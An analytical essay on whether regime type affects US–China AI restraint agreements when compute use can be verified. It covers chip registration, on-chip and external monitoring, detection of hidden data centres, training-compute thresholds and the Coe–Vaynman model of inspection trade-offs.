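# Does regime type still matter for AI restraint once compute use can be verified?

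## The claim that verification can replace trust between regimes

Two rival states may each prefer to slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) if the other does too, yet both race ahead because neither can be sure what the other is doing. Most writing on this problem focuses on the United States and China. Some researchers and policy analysts propose that each government monitor how the other uses the specialised chips that AI runs on, so that each could hold back without having to trust the other's political system. Whether this would work between a democracy and an autocracy is disputed, and diplomats and strategists argued over the same question throughout the history of nuclear arms control.

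Restraint means holding back from AI development or deployment that a state could otherwise pursue, usually on condition that rivals do the same. Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) or simply in chips. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes unilateral verification, such as satellite imagery and spying, from cooperative verification, in which the monitored state takes an active part. On-site inspection, where foreign or international inspectors visit places inside the monitored state, is cooperative. Compute gets attention because it is physical. Harack and colleagues point out that governments can place checkable controls on chips more easily than on data or algorithms,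 the other main inputs to AI.

How sure a government must be of its rival's restraint before it holds back depends on how it values the possible outcomes. Suppose, for illustration, that it values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a mutual race at 2, and holding back while the rival races at 0. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q). Restraint is better when q is above two thirds, so good information about the rival can be enough. If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is better whatever the rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the comparison that Harack and colleagues use. Certainty about the rival then no longer helps by itself. Verification can still help, but only because the rival would notice cheating and respond, for instance by restarting its own programme. Much of the disagreement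 over AI pacts is about which of these two situations a real government is in.

### How the three main powers are ruled

Regime type is how a state is ruled, on a scale from liberal democracy to closed autocracy, with subtypes such as party-state, military and personalist rule. A standard measure comes from the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project. Its latest report, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), sorts countries into four classes. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but falls short on freedom of expression, freedom of association or fair voting. An electoral democracy meets those standards, and a liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, civil liberties, and equality before the law.

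For 2025, Nord and colleagues class China as a closed autocracy, Russia as an electoral autocracy and the United States as an electoral democracy. The United States had been classed as a liberal democracy for over 50 years, and given the margin of error it may still be one. On V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, the United States scores 0.57, Russia 0.06 and China 0.04. Four of the project's five principal investigators warn, in a commentary in the same volume, that the cutoffs between classes are arbitrary. Russia and China, for example, are in different classes despite having almost the same score.

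The American score was 0.75 a year earlier. The investigators attributed most of the fall to weaker media freedom and Congress's failure to hold the executive to account, while the quality of elections did not change. Journalists and legislators are among the people most likely to expose a secret government programme, so this decline is more directly relevant to verification than a fall in electoral quality would be. It also shows that a country's regime can change considerably during a single treaty.

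### The case for a pact without trust

The strong form of the claim is that with good enough monitoring, neither side's intentions nor its institutions matter. Few people state it so bluntly, but Wagman (2026) comes close in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. Wagman is a former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and now a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School. He was writing in September 2026, just after Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for "pacing the frontier".

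Wagman's best argument is that the two sides would have to agree on very little. Washington and Beijing are unlikely to agree on surveillance, censorship, military use or the values AI should serve. But neither gains from losing control of a system that can copy itself, speed up the development of its own successors or enable a biological attack. Wagman therefore proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs, such as an unusual jump in compute use or a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. If these signs appeared, they would slow or pause specified development steps.

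Wagman concedes that perfect verification is impossible and says the aim should be to make detection likely enough, and the resulting loss large enough, that compliance is the rational choice. As a rough formula, a state complies when p × L is greater than G, where p is the chance of detection, L the loss if others detect the cheating, and G the gain from cheating. If a hidden training run is worth 10 and exposure would mean a loss of 40, the chance of detection has to be greater than one in four. The idea is attractive because the formula doesn't include trust. But regime type could affect how easily a state hides a project, how much its leader suffers from exposure, and how much the leader wants what cheating would bring. Monitoring alone also doesn't impose the loss, so somebody has to do that.

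The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, makes a more technical case in an August 2026 report on AI systems that automate AI research. It describes compute verification as a way to check how "untrusted counterparties" use the chips in their data centres. IFP argues that governments that wanted a reliable international agreement today would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut data centres down. Better tools would let them limit only the most dangerous work. IFP cites as precedent the "zero-trust" methods with which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear non-proliferation while competing in almost everything else. It doesn't expect the rivalry with China to fade, and the same report recommends more American spying on Chinese AI developers and tighter controls on chip exports.

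The verification tools are far from ready. IFP considers none of them mature and estimates that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on the problem. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing would be unverifiable if governments adopted them now, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. The strong claim therefore depends on engineering progress that is still uncertain. Its political premise, that institutions stop mattering once monitoring is good, can be tested against agreements that governments have already tried to verify.

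Researchers in both the United States and China have made versions of this argument. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, propose a coalition led by the two countries to halt dangerous AI development, and make verification central because the parties do not trust each other. In Beijing, Dong (2026) argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that people who want to rebuild trust before cooperating have the order wrong. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* puts trust first, arguing that red lines and limits on releasing models might come eventually, but only after gradual confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, make the more modest claim that verification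 can give countries greater confidence that others are keeping their commitments, which falls short of making trust unnecessary.

### The case that aims come first

Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, rejects the claim that verification can replace trust. Trachtenberg, a former senior Pentagon official, is writing about nuclear weapons, but the argument also applies to AI. Trachtenberg argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing international order, while China and Russia want to replace it with one that suits their "authoritarian worldviews", and that greater transparency about weapons will not change what they want. Trachtenberg quotes the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when needed least. The United States could easily reach agreements with Britain or France but has no use for them. Agreements with adversaries would be useful,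 but the two sides' aims are too far apart to reach them.

The best evidence against this claim is that a state can keep to a treaty's limits and still defeat its purpose. American officials hoped that the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences would discourage the Soviet Union from building large offensive forces, but Trachtenberg notes that the largest Soviet build-up of such forces came afterwards. Perfect monitoring of missile defences would not have prevented it. An AI pact that capped the size of training runs could fail in the same way if one side focused on improving its algorithms.

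This is a weaker argument about regime type than it looks, though, because it depends on a wish to overturn the existing order, which a dissatisfied democracy could have and a contented autocracy might lack. Britain and France are American allies as well as democracies, so Gray's remark cannot separate the effect of alliance from that of democracy. Wagman could also reply that a pact against catastrophe requires the parties to agree only on avoiding one outcome, not on how the world should be ordered.

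Trachtenberg's point seems strongest when applied to the terms of a deal. IFP estimates that the United States leads in AI capability by about eight months, and a pause would tend to preserve that lead. A government that intends to overtake the United States therefore has a reason to refuse a pause or cheat on it, however well it can verify American compliance. This is an obstacle to a deal, but it is an effect of regime type only if autocracies are more likely than democracies to have that ambition.

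### Acceptance, evasion and interpretation

Even if the two sides' aims are compatible, how a state is ruled could still affect whether it lets inspectors in, whether it cheats successfully, and how others interpret unclear evidence.

Much depends on whether a state accepts inspection. Harack and colleagues judge that outside observation can reveal the broad outline of a rival's chips and power supply, but not reliably what the computers are doing. Verifying detailed rules therefore requires the inspected state's cooperation. A closed autocracy might refuse because secrecy helps keep its rulers in power, and foreign inspectors interview engineers and keep records. But a ruler who faces no opposition can also open every data centre by decree, while in a democracy companies may sue and legislators may refuse to ratify the agreement. Any government may also refuse because inspectors could see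 military secrets unrelated to the agreement.

Nuclear inspectors distinguish between a correct declaration, in which everything stated is true, and a complete one, which leaves nothing out. The same distinction helps explain how a state could evade compute verification. Suppose a state declares ten data centres and the number of chips in each. Inspectors visit all ten and find that the chip counts match and that no training run there has exceeded the limit. They have shown that the declaration is correct but not that it is complete, because the state could have an undeclared eleventh data centre inside a mountain.

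The strong claim looks plausible for correctness under any kind of government, because correctness depends mostly on instruments and access to known places. Completeness requires confidence about everywhere else. IFP concedes that technical verification works only if each party is highly confident that the other has no large unreported data centres, and it assigns much of that job to intelligence agencies. The search may also have to cover other countries, since IFP notes that American and Chinese developers both use large amounts of compute abroad. And if developers can train one large model across many scattered sites, as Harack and colleagues assume to be cautious, inspectors have to look for small facilities as well as big ones.

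Institutions are most likely to matter when a state tries to hide a data centre. The site needs builders, electricians and engineers, and in a country with a free press one of them may talk. In a closed autocracy the same person risks much more and has fewer people to tell. But democracies also run classified programmes, and some stay secret for a long time.

Interpretation matters because evidence often fits both a violation and an innocent explanation. A sudden rise in a site's power use might be a forbidden training run or a new commercial service. Suppose such a signal is three times as likely if the state is cheating as if it is not. An observer who began with a 10 per cent suspicion of cheating should now be at 25 per cent, and one who began at 50 per cent should be at 75. With the two-thirds threshold from the earlier example, the first observer stays in the agreement and the second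 leaves, although both saw the same data and reasoned correctly from it. An observer may well base the starting probability, called a prior, on how the other state is ruled. Dong makes a similar point, writing that rivalry makes "the same facts look different from different capitals", and grants that it would be naive to expect verification to remove politics completely.

A higher prior that autocracies are cheating may be prejudice or a sensible response to their record. In both cases, better sensors reduce the prior's influence by making innocent and guilty explanations easier to tell apart, but the prior will still have some influence as long as some ambiguity remains.

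### Separating regime type from other causes

Autocracies that resist inspection often differ from democracies in other ways, so a count of which states refused and which agreed is weak evidence about the effect of regime type. Military weakness is one rival explanation. A weaker state has more to fear from showing a stronger one where its forces are and how few it has, whether or not it holds elections. Fear of overthrow is harder to separate from regime type, because an autocrat who falls may lose far more than office. But the two don't always go together, since some autocrats are secure and some elected leaders fear a coup. A change of leader can also reverse a country's policy while its institutions stay the same.

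A case helps decide between these explanations when one factor changes and the others stay the same. If a state accepts inspectors after a new leader takes over the same ruling party, regime type cannot explain the change, although it may explain why one person could make it so quickly. If a state democratises and only then opens up, while its military position stays the same, that favours regime type. A weak democracy that refuses inspection, or a strong and secure autocracy that accepts it, is more useful evidence than another secure democracy that accepts or weak autocracy that refuses. Records of what leaders said in private also help, since a government that fears for its survival will usually give some other reason in public.

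Historians can only study the cheating that somebody exposed, which biases the historical record in a way that is difficult to correct. If democracies leak more, their violations will be over-represented among the known cases. But if inspectors and intelligence agencies look harder at autocracies, autocratic violations will be over-represented instead.

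## What monitoring of AI chips can and cannot establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), lists four things a government has to check to know how a rival uses its AI chips: whether the rival did the computing it declared, whether that computing obeyed the rules, whether its known data centres ran any large jobs that it left out, and whether it has large groups of chips that it never declared. The first check is about whether the declaration is correct, and the last two are about whether it is complete. The second is separate because an accurate declaration can still describe forbidden work. The framework covers only large jobs, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months.

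A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check, so the overall chance of catching it is roughly the chance that this check succeeds. Suppose inspectors would catch a false declaration 95 per cent of the time but a hidden data centre only 20 per cent of the time. Then p in Wagman's formula is 0.2. In the earlier example, a state complied only if p was above 0.25, so the pact would fail however good the checks on declared sites were.

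Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three are technical, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers and staff whom inspectors interview. In principle, any one layer could be enough to answer all four questions, and the others would serve as backups. The table summarises their assessment.

| Layer | What it can show | Access it needs | What it could expose | Maturity |
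|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which code and data produced a model | Chip designs, approved system software, spot checks | Chip designs, and models if the security fails | Some features on sale, but probably breakable by a state |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared job | Devices inside data centres, unencrypted data or the keys | Models, data and code | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
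| Physical sensors, with re-running of samples | Whether total chip use matches the declared jobs | Sensors on site, a trusted computer to repeat the work | Patterns of use, and models if the trusted computer leaks | Simple sensors, unsolved analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach that staff know about | Regular contact with staff | Unrelated secrets that staff know | Nearly ready, effectiveness unclear |
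| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies in the official account | Access to staff | Unrelated secrets that staff know | Nearly ready, effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Any breach, including hidden sites | No cooperation from the other state | Spying methods, if a government publishes its evidence | In use, effectiveness unclear |

### Counting the chips

Verification would start with each government declaring its large data centres and their owners, and preferably registering every AI chip by a unique number. Tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines for printing them, and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory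 and follow it through testing and packaging to a declared data centre.

Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically sufficient for new chips today, partly because governments could stop production as a last resort. They do not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty obstacles, which could be the larger problem. A register would also have to cover chips designed by Chinese companies such as Huawei. The opportunity may not last, either. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that chip manufacturing is becoming less concentrated over about the same period that engineers would need to develop the missing verification tools.

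At the data centre, inspectors would compare the chips with the register, check the building against its plans and install tamper-evident cameras. This would reveal where the data centres are and who owns them. Baker and colleagues consider that information less sensitive than how the owners use the data centres, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

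### Checking what the chips did

A chip count establishes how much computing a state could do, but not what computing it did, which governments have little experience of checking. The European Union's AI Act and a since-revoked American executive order both set thresholds by number of computing operations, but Ansari finds that regulators relied on companies to report their own figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

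The most detailed evidence would come from the chips themselves, using two existing security features. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software. Confidential Computing lets two parties feed encrypted data into a program both have examined and receive only the result, with a digital signature showing that the approved program produced it. With both features, a chip could sign a record of the code and data behind each model, and inspectors could confirm that a model complied with the rules without seeing the model. The UK AI Security Institute has used Confidential Computing to pilot private safety tests with Anthropic.

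It is much less certain whether these features would withstand a hostile government. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in related Intel and AMD technologies in 2024 alone. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

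New features would take longer still. Ansari, who rates the maturity of 20 hardware mechanisms, cites an estimate that on-chip meters that count operations need 18 months to 4 years of development and another 4 years to become widespread. If chip companies had started in April 2026, when Ansari was writing, the meters would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because engineers can add them to existing chips and design them for security instead of speed. One such device, a network tap, records a random sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors compare the sample with what the declared job should produce. But a tap could capture all of that data only if manufacturers redesigned proprietary hardware right beside the chips. Taps farther away are easier to install but miss more of the data.

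Other sensors measure power, temperature or electromagnetic signals, from which inspectors can estimate how much computing a site did. Suppose a declared site has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, about the peak speed of an Nvidia H100. At 40 per cent utilisation, meaning the chips do 40 per cent of their theoretical maximum, the site does about 3.1 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. If its owner declares jobs totalling 2 × 10^25 operations, about a third of the computing is undeclared. But if utilisation was 30 per cent, the site did only 2.3 × 10^25 operations and most of the gap disappears. Baker and colleagues therefore expect external sensors to suit rules under which a small undeclared fraction does not matter much.

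Software can also guess what kind of job a cluster is running. Ansari reports that classifiers have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. The classifiers can achieve that accuracy when the data centre's operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested them against an operator trying to fool them.

Inspectors can also test a declaration by repeating part of the declared training. During training, the developer saves copies of the unfinished model and hands over a cryptographic commitment to each one, a short string of characters that fixes the contents without revealing them. Inspectors later choose random segments of training between saved copies, re-run them, and check whether the results approximately match. If 5 per cent of the segments are false and re-running always exposes a false one, a sample of 60 will catch the developer with probability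 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent. In practice, re-running may miss some false segments. Baker and colleagues say that a developer might be able to fake results it never computed, and the tests to prevent this are unfinished.

Re-running also requires the model, its data and its code, which are a company's most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. It would take in the secret material and release only a verdict on compliance.

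A more modest approach is to audit a company's own records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each AI company to log every job it runs and the chip-hours it used. They argue that their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even for companies with strong reasons to cheat. For a company with a million chips, an error of 6 per cent is still equivalent to 60,000 chips.

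Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy external devices within several months of focused effort, whereas new on-chip features would take several years. The estimate of several months is plausible for the devices but seems optimistic for a working system. Precise checks might need a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them, and the methods for interpreting the data are incomplete. In 2026 Ansari still found that the mechanisms a treaty would need most were the least mature.

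### A trusted third party beside the chip

Governments could keep their secrets if an inspector they all trusted did the checking and reported only whether each had complied. It is very hard to find an inspector that every major power would accept. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a device to do the checking instead.

In the flexHEG design, the AI chip shares a sealed case with a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything that goes to or from the AI chip passes through this processor, which can keep a record of the work. Processors across thousands of chips then combine their records into one signed statement, for example that a model took fewer than 10^25 operations to train. Another government learns that the statement is true, but not the exact number or anything else about the model. If someone tries to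 open the case, a separate circuit erases the secret key that signs the statements, and can also permanently disable the AI chip.

The processor could also enforce rules by blocking any job that breaks limits the participating governments have approved. Owners might have to install an update every three months or so to keep their chips working. Enforcement would prevent breaches instead of only revealing them, but it would give whoever approves the updates power over everyone else's chips. Petrie and colleagues recognise that this power could be abused and suggest requiring several major states to approve each rule. They also concede that a state able to make chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing them without the device.

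Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the device is feasible, but say that strong physical security and sophisticated protocols could take several years to develop. Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much the extra processor would slow the AI chip down, and that relying on one processor creates a single point of failure. There are also some rules that no such device could check compliance with. For example, a program that looks for weaknesses in software does the same computing whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them.

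### Who builds the monitor

FlexHEG would reduce the need to trust the other government only if both sides trusted the device. The inspecting state has to worry that the device might report falsely, and the inspected state that it could be used to spy on or sabotage data centres, a concern that China's government has already raised about American chips. Both states would also have to trust whoever designs, makes and certifies the device.

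Design is probably the easiest part to check. Baker and colleagues recommend that both sides use the same simple, open-source device, which experts from each could examine and perhaps develop together. Manufacturing is harder to check because a factory could add something that is not in the plans. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. Inspectors could take apart a random sample, but they would have to infer that the remaining devices were the same.

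A monitor doesn't have to be as fast as an AI chip, however, so the two sides could make it together in an older-generation factory. This looks like the best option available. It wouldn't work for features built into the AI chips themselves, because those chips need the most advanced factories, and how two rivals could verifiably produce them together is an open question.

The two governments could each test and certify the devices, or leave certification to an international body. The inspected state might find such a body easier to trust, but Baker and colleagues warn that it could take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services. Ansari argues for a standard like that of nuclear inspections, in which interference may be possible but leaves evidence. That is easier to achieve than a perfectly secure device, but inspectors must keep coming back to check for signs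 of interference.

Regime type has little effect on whether a sealed device works. It could affect confidence in the supply chain, since each side will ask whether the other's government, democratic or autocratic, could secretly order a manufacturer to alter the devices.

### Finding undeclared chips

Devices on declared chips provide no evidence about chips that a state never declared. Enforcement built into every chip would help with future production, but not with the millions of chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail first.

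Koopmanschap and Barten start with data from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Using permits, company documents and satellite images, researchers located the facilities that house about 15 per cent of these chips. They traced far more of them, 15.7 million, to a company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million have Chinese owners and 3.4 million belong to others, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Even then, identifying a chip's owner would not establish its location.

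Satellites are good at detecting large sites. A facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building of its size. In one test, an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. The cooling equipment at a 1 MW site resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and a 0.1 MW site has no distinctive features visible from outside. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites. Only 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are thought to exceed 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much power.

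Those figures apply only if nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state is trying to, outsiders cannot rule out hidden facilities equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They admit that the 10 MW figure rests on a single open-source study and that intelligence agencies may do better. They do not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

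A state's institutions could make a real difference to monitoring, because public researchers depend on permits, company filings and news reports, which a government that controls information can withhold. The global count of data centres above 10 MW probably omits many Chinese ones. But about three quarters of the chips without an identified owner are not attributed to China, so an open society does not guarantee a complete list.

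### How much a hidden cluster could do

Suppose a state has 30,000 undeclared chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the total is:

30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 9.3 × 10^25 operations

The chips would be about 0.15 per cent of the world's stock and 3 per cent of the million or so that might remain unaccounted for. They would draw roughly 30 MW. Satellites would probably find such a site if its owner did not try to hide it, but it is within the range that Koopmanschap and Barten say outsiders cannot rule out.

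In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, revealed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes the later stages of training and calls it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on compute verification.

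That reaction is largely justified, with some qualifications. Another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. A hidden project would also need algorithms as good as Anthropic's, and the company believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors. The figure covers only the training of finished models, and developers also need chips for experiments and for running the model afterwards. So 30,000 chips would not be enough to replicate Anthropic in secret, but a state that already had the methods could use them to train a model near the frontier.

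The choice of threshold makes this harder. Koopmanschap and Barten list four treaty proposals that ban training runs above a fixed limit. Two set the limit at 10^27 operations, one at 10^25, and the fourth, by Scher and colleagues, at 10^24. The table shows how many chips a 90-day run at each limit would need, under the same assumptions as before.

| Limit on training operations | Chips needed for 90 days | Approximate power |
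|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 320 MW |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 32 MW |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 3 MW |
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.3 MW |

Under a limit of 10^27 operations, a state could declare the 30,000-chip run, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models would also have been legal. A limit of 10^24 would ban those models if their training compute was anywhere near 10^26, but a state could break that limit with a few hundred chips, far fewer than satellites can reliably find. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that domestic rules for large developers apply from 10^25 operations instead of 10^26, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

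### What better algorithms do to a threshold

Any fixed threshold also covers less over time, because developers need less and less computing to reach the same capability. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the improvement at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The number of chips needed for a 90-day run would fall from 32,000 to about 5,400 and then to about 900. After about eight months, it would drop below 10,000, the size at which detection by satellite starts to get difficult.

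Estimates of the rate vary widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares them. An older study, using data from 2012 to 2023 and counting only the first stage of training, found a threefold improvement a year. MIRI's own estimate for 2023 to 2025 is 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It includes later training and measures how quickly developers can match a capability others have already reached, which is the relevant measure for a hidden project. At the threefold rate, the eight months become about 13, and at MIRI's rates they become three to five. All these figures assume that the hidden project has access to the latest methods. Faster chips would shrink the necessary site further.

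Hidden clusters would undermine a long pause most. While developers race, a hidden cluster that can only train a model as good as last year's best is still a year behind. If the declared projects stop and algorithms keep improving, the same cluster gets closer to the frontier every month and may eventually pass it. Governments could slow that progress by also restricting large experiments on new algorithms, though Baker and colleagues think such restrictions would have serious drawbacks. They doubt that verification could prevent violations indefinitely, but think it should give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before others acquire those capabilities.

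Another response is to limit what models can do, regardless of how much computing they took. Kaplan was replying to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss would reflect better algorithms, which a count of operations does not. But inspectors can only measure a model they know about, so this would make checks on declared projects more useful without helping to find hidden ones.

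For those, a government can keep the threshold high and accept that the treaty misses many capable models, or lower it and search more widely. At 10 MW, the search covers roughly a thousand known data centres and any hidden ones of similar size. At 0.1 MW, it covers tens of thousands, along with a vast number of ordinary buildings. Many of the places inspectors would ask to enter would have nothing to do with AI.

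## Why a state with nothing to hide may still refuse inspectors

A government that complies with an agreement can still have good reasons to keep inspectors out. An inspector who visits an air base to confirm that it has no secret data centre also sees the aircraft, the guards and the condition of the equipment. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency-security trade-off, because access that proves compliance can also expose secrets a rival could exploit. Their formal model of the trade-off gives regime type a definite but limited role.

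### The choice to open or stay closed

In the model, state B might arm and state A wants to stop it. They bargain over disputed issues in rounds. Each round, A either offers B a share or takes costly action against it, such as an invasion, support for a coup, sanctions or a matching arms build-up. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. If B accepts, it decides whether to try to arm. A learns of a successful attempt at once, because B wants to use its new strength in the bargaining. A may not detect a failed attempt, but is more likely to if B is open to monitoring.

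Admitting inspectors can give a state's rival an advantage in a conflict, because monitoring may reveal targets, weaknesses or potential recruits for a coup.

Without a deal, B arms and stays closed to inspectors so that A cannot exploit what it would see. Coe and Vaynman point out in an online appendix that staying closed "has nothing to do with concealing his arming", since A already expects B to arm. A state with no weapons programme could refuse inspectors for the same reason, as Coe and Vaynman think Iraq did before the 2003 war, so a refusal is weaker evidence of a weapons programme than it seems.

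### The floor

In a deal, B agrees not to arm and A offers it a larger share in return. Both gain, because they avoid the cost of an arms race or a war. B has no reason to cheat if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλW

The right-hand side is what B expects to gain by cheating. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. W is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if A caught and punished it. The discount factor δ, which is below 1, reduces the value of anything that arrives a round later.

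The left-hand side is what B expects to lose. S is the surplus from the deal, meaning the value both sides save by avoiding conflict, and it is the most A can offer B as a reward. A detects a failed attempt with probability τ. B loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, which A always notices, or if it fails and A detects it. B therefore loses the reward with probability λ + τ(1 − λ), which corresponds to the p in Wagman's rough formula.

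Suppose that δ is 0.95, which makes the disputed issues worth 20 in total over all future rounds. Without a deal, an arms race leaves A with 13 and B with 5 and wastes the other 2, so S is 2. Successful arming would give B 17, so W is 12. An attempt costs 0.05 and succeeds one time in ten. Then:

0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 2 ≥ −0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 12

0.19 + 1.71τ ≥ 1.09

τ ≥ 0.53

State A needs at least a 53 per cent chance of detecting a failed attempt. If its satellites and spies can provide that, it can make a deal with State B without inspectors. Otherwise, a deal requires State B to let inspectors in.

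### The ceiling

The more A sees, the better it would do in a conflict. If A sees enough, it would rather attack or outbuild B than keep to the deal. B can foresee this, so it will not open up that far. The deal survives only if what A could get by exploiting B's openness and what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming add up to no more than the total of 20. With these numbers, that means monitoring can raise A's payoff from conflict from 13 to at most about 13.85.

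How much monitoring that allows depends on how much each visit gives away. Suppose A's own intelligence already gives it a 20 per cent chance of detection, and its military advantage grows in proportion to any further detection. If B's ceiling is 0.8, any level of monitoring between 0.53 and 0.8 will support a deal. If B's sites gave away three times as much for the same gain in detection, its ceiling would be only 0.4 and no deal would be possible, although it would be no more tempted to cheat. (The example keeps the floor fixed, whereas in the full model exposure can move it too.)

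If inspections gave the inspecting state no military advantage, there would be no limit on how much monitoring the other state would accept. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal would then always be possible, and that monitoring would never have to be perfect. This result is close to a formal version of the claim that good monitoring makes regime type irrelevant.

The proof assumes that B can make only a little progress towards arming before A reacts, which may not hold for AI. If the chance of success in each round rises from 10 to 15 per cent and nothing else changes, the floor rises from 0.53 to 0.85. Above about 17 per cent, even certain detection is not enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) makes this point in practical terms: an inspector who discovers a forbidden training run after the developer has finished and copied the model is too late to give warning.

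### Where regime type enters

Coe and Vaynman compare two imaginary states. In one, a free press reports on the economy, the armed forces and politics, and civilian firms run the sites that inspectors need to see. In the other, the government controls the press, and the army runs the sites and helps maintain order at home. Inspectors in the second state might learn about its other weapons, the condition of its economy, corruption, or dissent among its officers. These are colocated secrets, meaning sensitive information that is unrelated to the agreement but exposed at the sites inspectors must visit. The second state has more of them, so the limit on how much inspection it will accept is lower.

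This comparison combines press censorship, which is part of regime type, with ownership of the sites, which is only loosely related to it. A democracy's government may own its weapons laboratories, and an autocracy may leave most of its data centres to commercial firms. For an AI agreement, who else uses a data centre could matter more than whether the country holds free elections.

Regime type also affects how much A can learn without B's help. An open society is easier to monitor from outside, so a deal with it may need fewer inspections or none. Coe and Vaynman therefore predict that pairs of open adversaries will reach agreements more easily than pairs of closed ones. They leave that prediction for others to test, which will be difficult because few pairs of democracies are hostile enough to need such agreements.

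The same model predicts that an open but vulnerable state will refuse inspectors. A democracy with depleted arsenals has a lot to lose from an inspection, which is how Coe and Vaynman explain Britain's resistance to inspections between the world wars. An autocracy whose strength is already well known might lose little. The same secret is also more dangerous if the rival that learns it is trying to overthrow the government.

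In an extension of the model where both states can arm and be monitored, a severe trade-off for either side is enough to prevent a deal. The United States could end a pact with China by refusing to open its military data centres, just as China could.

### How the technology moves the floor and the ceiling

A state may accept inspection of one technology and refuse it for another. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) attributes this to two properties of the technology.

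Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use of a technology from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they could convert it to military use. When distinguishability is low, the minimum access inspectors need to detect cheating is higher, and that minimum is harder to reach.

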